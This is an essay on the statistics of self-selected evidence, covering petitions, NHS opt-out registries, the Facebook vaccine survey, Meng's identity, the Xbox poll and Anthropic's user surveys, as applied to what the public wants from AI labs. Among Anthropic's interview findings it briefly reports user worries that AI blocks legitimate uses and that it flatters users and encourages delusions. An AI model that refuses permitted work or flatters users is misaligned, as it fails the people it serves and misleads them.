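# Petitions, Registries and Self-Selected Surveys as Evidence of What the Public Wants from AI Labs

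## What a count of signatures can and cannot show

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, announced that it would remove an older model, GPT-4o, from the chatbot two weeks later. In the announcement OpenAI (2026) put the share of users who still chose that model each day at 0.1%. Opponents of the removal had a different number, 21,900 signatures on a Change.org petition by mid-February, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*

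Both numbers can be correct. One is a share of daily users and the other is a count of people who endorsed a request, and neither measures how many ChatGPT users wanted to keep GPT-4o. The same difficulty arises whenever people ask an AI lab (a company that develops leading general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) to change how its systems behave and support the request with a count of signatures, registrations, comments or survey answers. The participants are self-selected, meaning that they chose to take part, and people with a particular view may have been more likely to do so. How useful a count is as evidence depends on how the participants came to take part and what claim it is used to support.

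### How people come to be in the count

A petition lists people who endorse a request and has no way to record disagreement, so visitors who think the request is a bad idea leave no trace. Organisers recruit largely through people who already agree, which is a sensible way to run a campaign but a poor way to measure opinion. *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, another Change.org petition to OpenAI, showed 513 signatures next to a call to reach 1,000 and a claim that petitions past that mark are five times more likely to win. Resistbot asks people who have signed *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, a September 2026 petition to the US Senate, to share the page, invite friends by text message and promote the campaign to "potential signers".

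A registry is a list on which people enter an instruction about how an organisation should treat them or their data. In England, for example, patients can tell the National Health Service (NHS) not to use their medical records for purposes beyond their own care. Anyone who does nothing gets the default, which here allows the NHS to use their records. News and campaigns prompt most registrations. When the government planned a new collection of family doctors' records in 2021, 107,429 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million more in June, according to Computing's *NHS data grab delayed again, after millions opt out*.

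A self-selected survey collects answers from whoever chooses to respond and, unlike a petition, can record a "no". The best-known failure is the 1936 straw poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine. It sent out 10 million ballots, got 2.3 million back and named the wrong winner of the presidential election, while George Gallup named the right one from a poll that used quotas for different kinds of people. Baker, Brick and colleagues (2013) note in *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling*, written for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, that the magazine had picked the winner correctly in every presidential election from 1920 to 1932. A record of correct results therefore doesn't show that a self-selected survey's next result will be right.

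Campaign pages sometimes combine a petition with a survey. Irreplaceable's *Does This AI Researcher's Warning Worry You?* (September 2026) quotes an alarming remark about AI, then asks visitors in a yes-or-no "poll" whether it makes them more worried. The total at the top of the page is given as "122 signers". A reader cannot tell how many of the 122 answered "no", or what the others signed.

Polling companies mostly use opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers, usually paid. Some join through banners, links and pop-up boxes on websites. The company then draws respondents from the panel to match the population on a few traits such as age and sex. Matching is better than accepting everyone who volunteers, but, as Gallup points out, nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the panel.

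In a probability sample, the researcher selects people, for instance by drawing telephone numbers at random, and every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. People can still refuse to answer, and OPRE (2024), a research office of the US government, warns that low response rates can bring back the bias that random selection removes. Probability samples still tend to be more accurate than opt-in samples. Pew Research Center compared several online samples with 28 benchmarks and found an average error of 2.6 percentage points for panels recruited by probability sampling and 5.8 points for opt-in samples.

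### Four claims a count may support

People use counts to support four quite different claims, and arguments slide easily from one to another.

The least demanding claim is a personal instruction, that a named person wants a certain treatment for themselves. It needs only a genuine person with authority over the matter. In September 2026 more than 44,000 people objected to the handling of their health records by the NHS's Federated Data Platform, which runs on software from the American company Palantir. *Palantir NHS data platform* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they relied on a British legal right to object, which requires an organisation to stop using someone's data unless it can give compelling and legitimate reasons to continue. A lone objector would have the same right, so the number of objectors does not strengthen any one person's claim.

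Many requests to AI labs fall short of being instructions because the people making them lack the authority to decide for everyone affected. A user can tell a lab not to train models on their own conversations, and the lab can comply for that user alone. A user who wants a model to refuse fewer medical questions from everybody is expressing an opinion about how the lab should treat other people. That opinion may be a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter the way an instruction about one's own data can.

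Intensity is how much the people who hold a view care about it. An act is evidence of intensity only if it requires some effort or sacrifice, because people who care only a little won't do it. Cancelling a subscription or writing a detailed complaint is therefore better evidence than typing a name and an email address. But organisers work hard to make participation easier. The campaign group 38 Degrees coordinated the 44,000 objections, and a legal filing that an organiser has already drafted may take hardly more effort than a signature. Even an act that takes a lot of effort shows only how strongly the participants feel. People who would lose from the change may feel just as strongly and have no list to sign.

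The third kind of claim concerns reasons, meaning facts and arguments that participants supply and that a reader can judge regardless of how many people support them. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, tells the public that it bases decisions on reasoning and scientific evidence, not a majority of votes, and that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. A reason has to be true and relevant, and someone has to have recorded it, which a bare total does not do. In the GPT-4o case, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that protesters had built the model into their work, had grown attached to it as a companion, and resented losing the choice. A lab could act on each of those points separately, but it could not learn any of them from the figure of 21,900.

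Prevalence, the share of a defined population that holds a view, is the hardest thing to infer from a count. The inference requires a denominator, meaning the population to compare the count with, and knowing how taking part relates to opinion.

The same count can look large or negligible depending on the denominator. In August 2026 a British health minister, James Frith, wrote to a parliamentary committee that about 60,000 more patients had opted out of data sharing over four months. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares that with England's population of roughly 57 million and gets 0.1%. The same 60,000 is a threefold increase on the 20,000 or so who opted out when the NHS announced the platform in 2023. Both comparisons are accurate, though people on each side of the argument will prefer a different one. The first bears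 on how many patients object, and the second on whether objections are growing.

Even with a registry, it is hard to infer people's opinions from whether they took part. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports a survey of 1,279 British adults in May 2026. Some 27% believed they had opted out of NHS data sharing, while the official rate was 5.62%. Among people comfortable with the use of their own data, 41% said they had opted out. At those rates, only about one in five of the people who think they have opted out can be on the register. The safer conclusion is that the register misses many people who believe they have opted out, not that it is full of people who don't mind data sharing. A further 36% of respondents did not know they could opt out, so absence from the register is poor evidence of consent.

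### Why a petition gives only a minimum

Suppose a service has 1 billion users and 100,000 of them, all genuine, sign a petition asking for a change. The signatures show that at least 0.01% of users support the change. The rest may include people who never heard of the petition, people who saw it and had no opinion, people who agreed but did not sign, and people who strongly opposed the change. The petition does not show how many users are in each group, so total support could be anywhere from 0.01% to nearly 100%.

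Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general form of this argument for election polls. Let *r* be the share of the population that takes part and *s* the share of participants who say yes. True support is then

*s* × *r* + *q* × (1 − *r*),

where *q* is the share of supporters among everyone who did not take part. With no knowledge of *q*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, support can lie anywhere between *s* × *r* and *s* × *r* + (1 − *r*). On a petition everyone says yes, so *s* equals 1 and the range runs from *r* up to 1. If somebody insists on a single estimate, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint, because it keeps the largest possible error as small as it can be. For the imaginary petition the midpoint is 50.005%, give or take 49.995 points. With no petition at all it would be 50%, give or take 50.

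More signatures narrow the range of possible support very little. A million signers would raise the minimum to 0.1% and leave the maximum unchanged. Adding a "no" button would not help much by itself either. If 100,000 people answered a self-selected survey and 70% said yes, support among the billion could still be anywhere from 0.007% to 99.997%. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, more respondents reduce the error due to chance but not the largest possible bias.

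One may object that this standard is too strict, since respectable polls also fail it. Dominitz and Manski apply their method to a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which pollsters telephoned more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump. With nothing assumed about the people who did not respond, the formula puts Trump's true support between about 0.7% and 99.4%, a range that hardly anyone would consider a fair summary of what the poll showed.

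Pollsters narrow the range by assuming that people who don't respond resemble respondents of the same age, region and so on. The assumption may fail, but pollsters can check it against election results and official statistics, as in Pew's comparison. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues accept that a survey of volunteers may support an estimate if its makers state a model of who took part and the model holds up. A petition can't support an estimate this way, because everyone on the list said yes, and reweighting it by age, region or anything else still gives 100% yes. Supporters also do the recruiting, so the link between signing and opinion is as strong as the organisers can make it. In self-selected data, even a weak link of that kind can produce a large error, even with an enormous number of participants.

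The same argument applies to the labs. A lab that replies "only 0.01% of our users signed" is treating every user who didn't sign as opposed, or at least indifferent, with no more justification than the campaign has for counting them all as supporters.

A signature count gives a minimum number of supporters only if the signers are distinct people who belong to the population in question. According to UK Government and Parliament's *How petitions work*, the British Parliament's petition site accepts only British citizens and UK residents and allows each person one signature per petition. People who sign an open web petition to an AI lab may never have used the product. Their views may still matter, but a count that includes them does not give a minimum number of users who support the petition.

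### Evidence and pressure

The public and the AI labs negotiate only in a loose sense. Nobody has authority to bargain on behalf of users, and there is no agreed forum in which a given level of support obliges a lab to do anything. On the parliamentary site, by contrast, a petition gets a government response at 10,000 signatures, and a parliamentary committee considers it for debate at 100,000. The committee will not consider petitions from other websites. The rules don't guarantee a result, but everyone knows in advance what response a given number of signatures will get. An AI lab decides for itself whether to answer and what to do. OpenAI kept GPT-4o for paying users days after protests in August 2025, as Fortune (2026) recounts, then retired it six months later.

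A count of signatures can serve as both evidence and pressure. It is evidence when it changes what a lab believes about people's wishes or reasons. It is pressure when it changes what the lab stands to lose by refusing, such as customers, reputation or the goodwill of legislators. One way to separate the two is to imagine a lab that already knows exactly what every user wants and why. If a petition would still change that lab's decision, it would do so through pressure. The Change.org petition *Stop OpenAI from retiring GPT-4o* is openly meant as pressure, asking people to sign to show OpenAI "the strength of the community" behind the model.

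A group can exert pressure without being a majority. Nearly 1.4 million people, about 2.5% of England's population, opted out of NHS data sharing in two months of 2021, and the government put its scheme on hold. Each opt-out was a valid personal instruction that also removed a record from the data the scheme was meant to collect. *NHS national data opt-outs* found that opt-out rates differed by region and demographic group, and that researchers cannot correct for the resulting gaps with the data they have. A small minority could therefore damage the project without showing what most patients thought. It is less clear how much the opt-outs contributed to the government's decision. In *The NHS Data Grab has been forced to be put on hold*, Hegarty claims part of the credit for the campaign group Foxglove, which was also pursuing a case with several partners at the time.

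Each side also has an interest in how others read the count. The campaigns director of 38 Degrees called the 44,000 objections to the Palantir platform a "public backlash" whose scale should alarm the government, which turns personal instructions into a claim about public opinion. NHS England instead treated them as individual requests, saying it would respond to them under data protection law.

OpenAI's 0.1% needs the same care as the petition's 21,900 signatures. The company did not say whether the denominator included free users, who had lost access to GPT-4o the previous August. If it did, the share among people able to choose the model was higher. Low daily use can mean that people don't want a model, but it can also mean that they rarely change the default. Willison (2025) quotes figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, showing that 7% of Plus subscribers and fewer than 1%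 of free users used ChatGPT's reasoning models on a given day before the release of GPT-5, and takes them as a sign that few people ever used the menu for switching models.

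## The 2021 vaccine survey on Facebook

No official record exists of what people think about the behaviour of AI models, so nobody can measure how far a survey of volunteers is from the true figure. COVID-19 vaccination is one of the few subjects that allow such a check. In 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled a count of first doses from state and local records, while several surveys asked American adults whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three of those surveys with the count. The largest, which recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week, was the furthest from the count.

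### Three surveys and one official count

The Delphi Group, a research team at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the Facebook survey, which gathered more than 4.5 million responses between January and May 2021. Over the same months, the US Census Bureau texted and emailed a random selection of households for its Household Pulse survey. The third survey, which the polling company Ipsos ran for the news site Axios, was much smaller. Ipsos drew its respondents from a panel it had recruited from randomly chosen postal addresses, and supplied tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

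| Survey | Answers per round | Share of invited people who answered | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 50% | 4.2 points |

The 50% figure for Axios-Ipsos slightly overstates its response rate, because it counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel. Even so, the surveys with more responses were less accurate.

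Readers of the two big surveys also had no warning that the estimates were wrong. Pollsters usually publish a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure 95 times in 100 if chance is the only source of error. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were the widest of the three and contained the CDC figure in 10 rounds out of 11. The Household Pulse intervals missed it in almost every round. The Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and were far from the CDC figure.

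Facebook drew a random sample of its active users and put a link to the survey at the top of their news feeds. According to *COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy January-May 2021 among 18–64 year old US adults*, roughly 100 million users a month got the offer and about 1.1 million responded. Inviting users at random doesn't prevent bias in which of them choose to click on the link. Inviting everybody, as Anthropic did when it asked all users of its chatbot Claude to take part in a survey, doesn't remove this problem either.

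A difference of less than one percentage point in response rates can produce a large error. For example, if half of all adults have had a first dose, and 1.34% of the vaccinated and 0.66% of the unvaccinated people invited answer the survey, the overall response rate will be 1% and the survey will show a vaccination rate of 67%, which is 17 points too high. Nobody could detect the difference in response rates from the answers alone.

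Vaccinated people were over-represented partly because the Facebook survey included too few people without a college degree. Their share was nearly 20 points below their share of the population, even after the researchers had weighted the data by counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily. The weights adjusted for age and gender but not for education or race. In the Household Pulse, 67% of people with postgraduate degrees reported a vaccination in late March, against 39% of people who had at most finished high school.

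Missing weights can't explain all of the error, though, because the Household Pulse did weight by education and race and was still 14 points off. Bradley and colleagues also took one round of the Axios-Ipsos data and reweighted it by age and gender alone, as the Facebook survey did. The result was about 2 points too high, when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. Most of the small survey's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos recruited people, not from how it weighted their answers. Political party and rural residence may account for some of the remaining error, but neither of the big surveys included a question about party, and US census agencies are not allowed to ask one.

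The CDC's count had faults of its own, such as late reports from the states, but only very large errors could explain these results. If the count were wrong by a tenth, a vaccination rate of 60% would move by 6 points, well short of the 17-point gap. Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a version of the same Facebook survey in India overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of its size was 14 points too high. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points, with most of them overestimating vaccination. Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the CDC figure.

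"Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake" converts each survey's error into an effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate. The Facebook survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. A random sample of nine people will typically miss a true share of about one half by 17 points.

The *Literary Digest* poll of 1936, a forerunner of such surveys, gave the Republican Alf Landon 54% of the vote and President Franklin Roosevelt 41%. Roosevelt won with 61%. *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) attributes the error mainly to the failure of most Roosevelt supporters to return their ballots, which a better mailing list would not have changed. It uses a Gallup poll from May 1937 that asked people how they had voted, whether they had received a *Digest* ballot and whether they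 had sent it back. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which relied on telephone directories and car registrations and so favoured people with money, but owners of cars and telephones had also backed Roosevelt. In three cities the magazine had polled between a third and all of the registered voters, and the results there were as wrong as everywhere else. The *Digest* had also asked people how they voted in 1932. Weighting the ballots by those answers would have put Roosevelt ahead, though with a large error remaining.

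### How a weak correlation produces a large error

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for the error of any such survey, and deriving it requires only averages. Meng, a statistician at Harvard, also co-wrote the vaccine study.

Each person in a population can be assigned two numbers. *G* is 1 if they support some change and 0 if they don't, and *R* is 1 if they answer the survey and 0 if they don't. The average of *G* over the whole population is the true level of support, and the average of *R* is *f*, the share of the population that answers.

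The survey reports the share of supporters among the people who answered. Only a supporter who answers has *R* × *G* equal to 1, so

survey result = average of (*R* × *G*) ÷ *f*.

Subtracting the true level of support gives the error:

error = [average of (*R* × *G*) − *f* × average of *G*] ÷ *f*.

The part in square brackets is what statisticians call the covariance of *R* and *G*. It is positive if supporters answer more often than other people, negative if they answer less often, and zero if there is no difference. A covariance always equals the correlation between the two numbers multiplied by the standard deviation of each, and the standard deviation of something that is only ever 0 or 1 is easy to find. For *R* it is √(*f* × (1 − *f*)). Dividing this by *f* leaves √((1 − *f*)/*f*), and the result is Meng's identity:

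error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between answering and supporting the change, and *σ* is the standard deviation of opinion, which is 0.5 when opinion is evenly divided.

The identity makes no assumption about how people came to answer, though it does assume they answered truthfully. Its weakness in practice is that *ρ* cannot be calculated from the survey alone, because the data include only people who answered and so cannot show how answering relates to opinion. Bradley and colleagues could calculate *ρ* only because the CDC had supplied the true vaccination rate.

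Suppose an AI service has 1 billion users, and 100,000 of them answer a question on which the users as a whole are evenly split. Here *f* is 0.0001, the square root is almost exactly 100, and *σ* is 0.5. If the correlation is 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the survey will show 55% support. A random sample of 100 people would typically be off by the same 5 points, so the 100,000 answers are about as accurate as 100 random ones. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 25 points, the survey will show 75% support, and the 100,000 answers are about as accurate as 4 random ones.

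This example is alarming because most research would treat a correlation of 0.005 as negligible, but the small number is a little misleading. Meng shows that the correlation can be restated as a gap between the response rates of the two sides. At 0.001, about 11 in every 100,000 supporters and 9 in every 100,000 opponents answer. At 0.005, the figures are 15 and 5, so supporters are three times as likely to answer. The correlation looks tiny because hardly anyone on either side answers. With so few answers from an evenly split population, it cannot go above about 0.01 even if every respondent is a supporter.

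Three to one seems too high for a dull survey about menu layout, but it could easily be too low for a survey about removing a model that some users love, if the link is being shared on their forums.

Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied the identity to a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The polling company YouGov drew the respondents from its opt-in panel and matched them to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Among people who went on to vote, the measured correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was −0.0030, compared with the −0.0045 that Meng reported for 2016. The survey covered between 0.02% and 0.06% of the voters in each state, not far from the 0.01% in the AI example.

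Chooi's state figures also show that the number of answers mattered little. The 4,035 answers from California estimated Trump's share of the vote only as accurately as 13 random answers would have, and the 88 from Wyoming as accurately as 17. These figures probably understate the survey's accuracy because they include respondents who never voted. Chooi used the data before the final weighting, which relies on the election result and so could not have been used to predict it.

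Collecting more answers helps only if the extra respondents are a fairer selection of people. Otherwise it leads to what Meng calls the big data paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Suppose the lab with 1 billion users advertises its survey more heavily and gets a million answers, with 55% again in support. The effective sample size is still about 100, but the published margin of error falls from 0.3 points to 0.1.

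Population size matters too, contrary to what most people learn about polls. A random sample of 1,000 describes a large country about as well as a small one because random selection keeps the correlation close to zero, and closer the larger the population is. With random selection from 1 billion users, the correlation would typically be about 0.00003 in size. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, there is no reason to expect a correlation that small, and their decisions don't become more balanced as the service grows.

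Labs face this problem in training as well as in surveys. One common way to shape a model's behaviour is to collect people's judgements of its answers and train the model to match them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* that these judgements usually come from self-selected samples, and that collecting more data does not reduce the resulting biases. They propose relying more on explicit rules and less on observed preferences. This avoids the sampling problem but requires deciding who writes the rules.

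### What the Facebook survey could still measure

The people who ran the Facebook survey did not accept that their data were worth fewer than ten answers. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) agree that the survey overestimated vaccination, but say they designed it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in each town, which required a huge sample. A survey that is always 10 points too high can still measure change, because the bias cancels out when one subtracts last week's figure from this week's.

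They tested the survey on a task closer to its purpose, ranking the states by vaccination rate. At the end of March 2021 its ranking agreed poorly with the CDC's, but most adults could not yet get a vaccine, and the states had such similar rates that they would have been hard for almost any survey to rank. By early May the rank correlation had reached 0.8, where 1 means identical order. In a simulation, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the Facebook survey's performance in late March and between 15,000 and 20,000 by the summer. A sample of 20, the effective size in an earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues, could not have ranked 50 states.

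Reinhart and Tibshirani are right on this point, and the published version of the vaccine study reports nearly the same correlation for May. Effective sample size depends on the question being asked of the data, so the figure of fewer than ten applies only to estimating what share of American adults had received a first dose.

Their argument about changes over time is weaker. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in mid-May, so the bias did not cancel out and the survey made vaccination appear to rise faster than it did. Bradley and colleagues think this could have happened without any change in people's habits of answering surveys. Early in the year, age and occupation largely decided who could get a vaccine. Later, people could choose, and those who chose vaccination may also have been more likely to answer surveys. The Delphi Group had also published estimates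 of the overall vaccination rate, which makes it harder to argue that the survey was never meant to measure it.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also complain that the correlation combines error from an unrepresentative sample with error from inaccurate answers. Some respondents may have said they had had a vaccine when they had not, and recruiting a better sample would not fix that. The complaint is fair, and Bradley and colleagues concede that their measure covers errors of every kind. But it matters more for deciding how to improve the survey than for deciding how far to trust it.

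For an AI lab, the exchange suggests that self-selected answers may be more reliable for comparing groups than for estimating how common a view is. If users in one country complain about refusals far more than users in another, the difference may well be real even though neither figure is accurate. The comparison depends on self-selection working in much the same way in both countries, so an organised campaign in one of them would make it unreliable.

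### How the Xbox poll corrected its sample

Volunteers can also produce an accurate estimate of a level. The best-known example is a poll that ran on Xbox, Microsoft's gaming platform, during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues describe 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, who could each answer once a day. Men made up 93% of respondents but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of respondents but 19% of voters. The unadjusted answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

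The researchers corrected the sample using multilevel regression and poststratification. When respondents first took part, they gave their sex, race, age, education, state, party, political ideology and 2008 vote. The method combines all the possible answers to divide the electorate into 176,256 groups, or cells. One cell might be white women over 65 in Ohio with a college degree who are moderate Democrats and voted for Obama in 2008.

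The next task is to estimate Obama's support in every cell. Averaging the answers within each cell would not work, since there were only about two respondents per cell and many cells must have had none. The researchers used a regression instead, which estimates how much each trait raises or lowers the chance of supporting Obama and adds up the effects for each combination. An older woman in Ohio then gets an estimate that draws on other women, other older people and other Ohioans. (Strictly, there were two regressions, one for the chance that a person supported either main candidate and one for the chance that this candidate was Obama.)

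The regression is called "multilevel" because it treats the effects of the states, for example, as variations around a common average. The estimate for a state with thousands of respondents depends mostly on their answers, while the estimate for a state with only a handful is pulled towards the average, so that a few odd answers can't produce a wild result.

Poststratification, the last and simplest step, averages the estimates for the cells, weighting each cell by its share of the electorate rather than its share of the sample. For example, if 45% of men and 55% of women support a candidate, a sample that is 93% male will show 45.7% support. Weighting the same estimates to an electorate that is 47% male gives 50.3%. The Xbox researchers took the sizes of their cells from interviews with 101,638 voters leaving polling stations in 2008.

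The day before the election, the corrected estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points from the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, half of the estimates were within 1.8 points. Even for women over 65, who must have been few on a gaming platform, the estimate was 49.5% for Obama, one point above the 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll.

This is one election, and the researchers did their analysis after they knew who had won, although they used cell sizes from 2008 so that a forecaster could have done the same at the time. The finding is still hard to dismiss, because a sample as lopsided as the *Literary Digest*'s, and probably more so, gave results as good as those of conventional polls.

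A follow-up by Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) bears on the claim that biased surveys can at least track change. Much of the apparent movement in the polls during the campaign came from changes in how willing Democrats and Republicans were to respond, and little came from people changing their minds. The researchers could tell the two apart because they had asked respondents about their party. Without that question, Obama would have appeared to lose support in any week when discouraged Democrats ignored the poll.

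### Testing a petition against the same conditions

This kind of correction works only if three conditions hold. The survey must record opposition as well as support. The researchers must know each respondent's relevant traits and how common each combination of those traits is in the population. And the traits must explain the selection, so that among people with the same combination of traits, those who answer have much the same opinions as those who don't.

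The Xbox poll's skew was unusually easy to correct. Party and past vote are strong predictors of how an American will vote, and exit polls show how many voters are in each group. Much of the skew also came from who uses a games console, which depends more on age and sex than on a wish to help Romney.

The Household Pulse had both kinds of answer and good information about its respondents, but it failed because education, race, age and sex did not fully explain who responded. The 2024 election survey had the same weakness. Chooi tried assuming that Trump voters would be as reluctant to answer in 2024 as in 2016 and adjusting for it in advance, and the typical error in a state fell from 13 points to 5. This method needs an earlier survey on the same question and a true figure to compare it with, such as an election result, and no such figure exists for opinions about a chatbot.

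A lab that surveys its own users is somewhere in between. It can offer both answers, and it knows the country, subscription and level of use of every account, whether or not the user responds. It probably doesn't know whether someone feels attached to a particular model or has had a bad experience with refusals, and these are likely to affect both a user's opinion and the decision to answer. The lab could run a partial check like the one the CDC's count made possible, by asking respondents something it already knows about all its users, such as whether they pay for a subscription, and comparing the results. A large error would show that the sample is unrepresentative, but a small one would be only mildly encouraging, because a survey can be accurate about subscriptions and wrong about other things.

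A petition fails at an earlier step because it records no opposition. It also lacks information about the signers, but that is easier to fix. An organiser may have little more than names and email addresses, but a lab could match the addresses to accounts if the organiser shared them and the signers agreed. The lab would then know how many signers were users and whether they were mostly, say, heavy users or subscribers, but not what similar users who hadn't signed thought.

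No trait could explain the selection in a petition, because opinion itself decides who signs. Unlike a list of young men who signed a petition, a survey of young men on a gaming platform includes many who disagree with each other. In the example with 1 billion users, 100,000 signatures would put the correlation at its maximum of 0.01 and the error at 50 points. As an estimate of support, the petition would be only as accurate as asking one user at random, which would also give either 0% or 100%. The signatures would still establish a minimum number of supporters, which one random user's answer cannot do.

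## Surveys run by Anthropic and OpenAI

AI labs can also survey people themselves. In late 2025 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, interviewed its users and had the polling company YouGov survey the American public. Earlier that year OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank answers that a chatbot might give. All three studies could record disagreement, which makes them more useful than a petition. But all the participants, including the people YouGov surveyed, were volunteers of some kind, and the headline percentages depend heavily on who they were and how the labs asked their questions.

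### Anthropic's two studies

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview about AI. According to *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, in 159 countries and 70 languages. A version of Claude conducted the interviews, working through a fixed list of questions and improvising follow-ups. It first asked about people's hopes, starting with what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Later it asked whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values.

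Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Claude assigned each person one main hope and any number of concerns, with an average of 2.3 concerns per person. The most common hope, at 19%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. The most common concern was that AI is unreliable (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%). About 11% of participants had no concerns.

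Anthropic gives two reasons why these results may be too positive. The participants were active users who already found AI worth their time, and the questions about hopes came first, so people may have focused on the positive and put less effort into later answers. Anthropic also argues that question order can't fully explain the results. People who valued AI for emotional support were about three times as likely to worry about becoming dependent on it, while for other pairs of hopes and fears the ratio was as low as 1.6. If the interview format had created these links, they should all have been about equally strong. This is a reasonable defence of the question order, but it doesn't rule out self-selection, because people with mixed feelings about AI may have been keener to talk about them.

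The regional results have a similar weakness. Claude rated 24% of interviews from sub-Saharan Africa as negative about AI, against 36% of those from western Europe. As with the Facebook survey's ranking of American states, the comparison is sound only if people in each group select themselves in much the same way. Anthropic suspects that its users are early adopters who are excited about new technology. Where few people use AI, those who do may be even more enthusiastic, which could explain some of the difference between the two regions.

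What the interviews offer that no petition could is a view of complaints that pull in different directions. Some 11.7% of participants worried that AI is too restricted, for example because it blocks legitimate uses, and 10.8% worried that it is too agreeable and encourages people's delusions. Applied to all 80,508 participants, those percentages come to about 9,400 and 8,700 people. Either group could fill a respectable petition, and a lab that received only one of the two petitions would have no idea that the other group existed. (The complaints aren't exact opposites, since a model can refuse too much and flatter too much at the same time.)

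The second study, the Anthropic Public Record, surveyed the general public, including people who never use AI. YouGov drew 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It ran the survey as 52 separate samples, one for each state plus the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them. Within each sample it set quotas for age, gender, education and race, then weighted the answers to match the population on the same traits.

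Respondents mostly chose from lists. They picked their top three hopes for AI from 17 options, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer. From a list of 20 possible harms, they marked each one that concerned them personally and rated how worried they were. Job loss came first at 64%, ahead of people losing the ability to think for themselves at 56%.

### Why job worries were 22% in one study and 64% in the other

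The two figures can't show that ordinary Americans are three times as worried about jobs as Claude users are, because they come from very different questions.

| | Claude interviews | Public Record |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone with a Claude account | Members of YouGov's American panel |
| How people raised the worry | In their own words, after an open question | By marking it on a list of 20 harms |
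| What counted | Claude classified the answer as a concern about jobs or the economy | A rating of at least "somewhat worried" |
| Result | 22% | 64% |

A list reminds people of worries they would not have mentioned in answer to an open question, where most people stop after two or three things. The Public Record also set a low bar, counting a person who was somewhat worried about job loss the same as one who was terrified of it.

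Anthropic's own figures roughly show how much of the 42-point gap comes from the questions. Nationality explains very little, since 25% of the interviewees in North America raised jobs or the economy, hardly more than among interviewees worldwide. Familiarity with AI explains somewhat more. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI every day at work were worried about job loss, 10 points below the national figure. A gap of almost 30 points remains between North American Claude users and Americans who use AI daily at work. These are not the same people, and nobody knows how the Claude users who agreed to an interview differ from those who ignored the invitation. But the wording and the scoring probably account for most of the difference.

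The results also depend on how researchers classify open answers. Anthropic put worries about unreliability at 27% when it classified answers to the question about concerns, and at 37% when it looked for the subject anywhere in the same interviews.

Human coders don't remove this problem. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI model should behave. Two human coders sorted a sample of the answers by the values they expressed, and their agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model and a human coder scored 0.55 on the same sample. A language model may therefore be about as good as a person at this job, but percentages from either include coding error, which is separate from any error caused by who took part.

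Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat such answers as a guide to what is at the top of people's minds, and the 22% is best understood that way too, as the share of participants who brought up jobs or the economy unprompted. The 64% is the share of respondents who reported at least some worry when they saw job loss on a list. A campaigner could quote either number accurately, but the two would leave very different impressions.

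Even figures from the same survey may not be comparable. Anthropic warns against comparing the Public Record's hopes with its fears, because respondents could choose only three hopes but any number of fears. The question about what would ensure that AI benefits humanity was also limited to three choices, and 27% included slowing AI development for safety. The other 73% can't be counted as opposed, because they could include people who wanted a slowdown but ranked it fourth.

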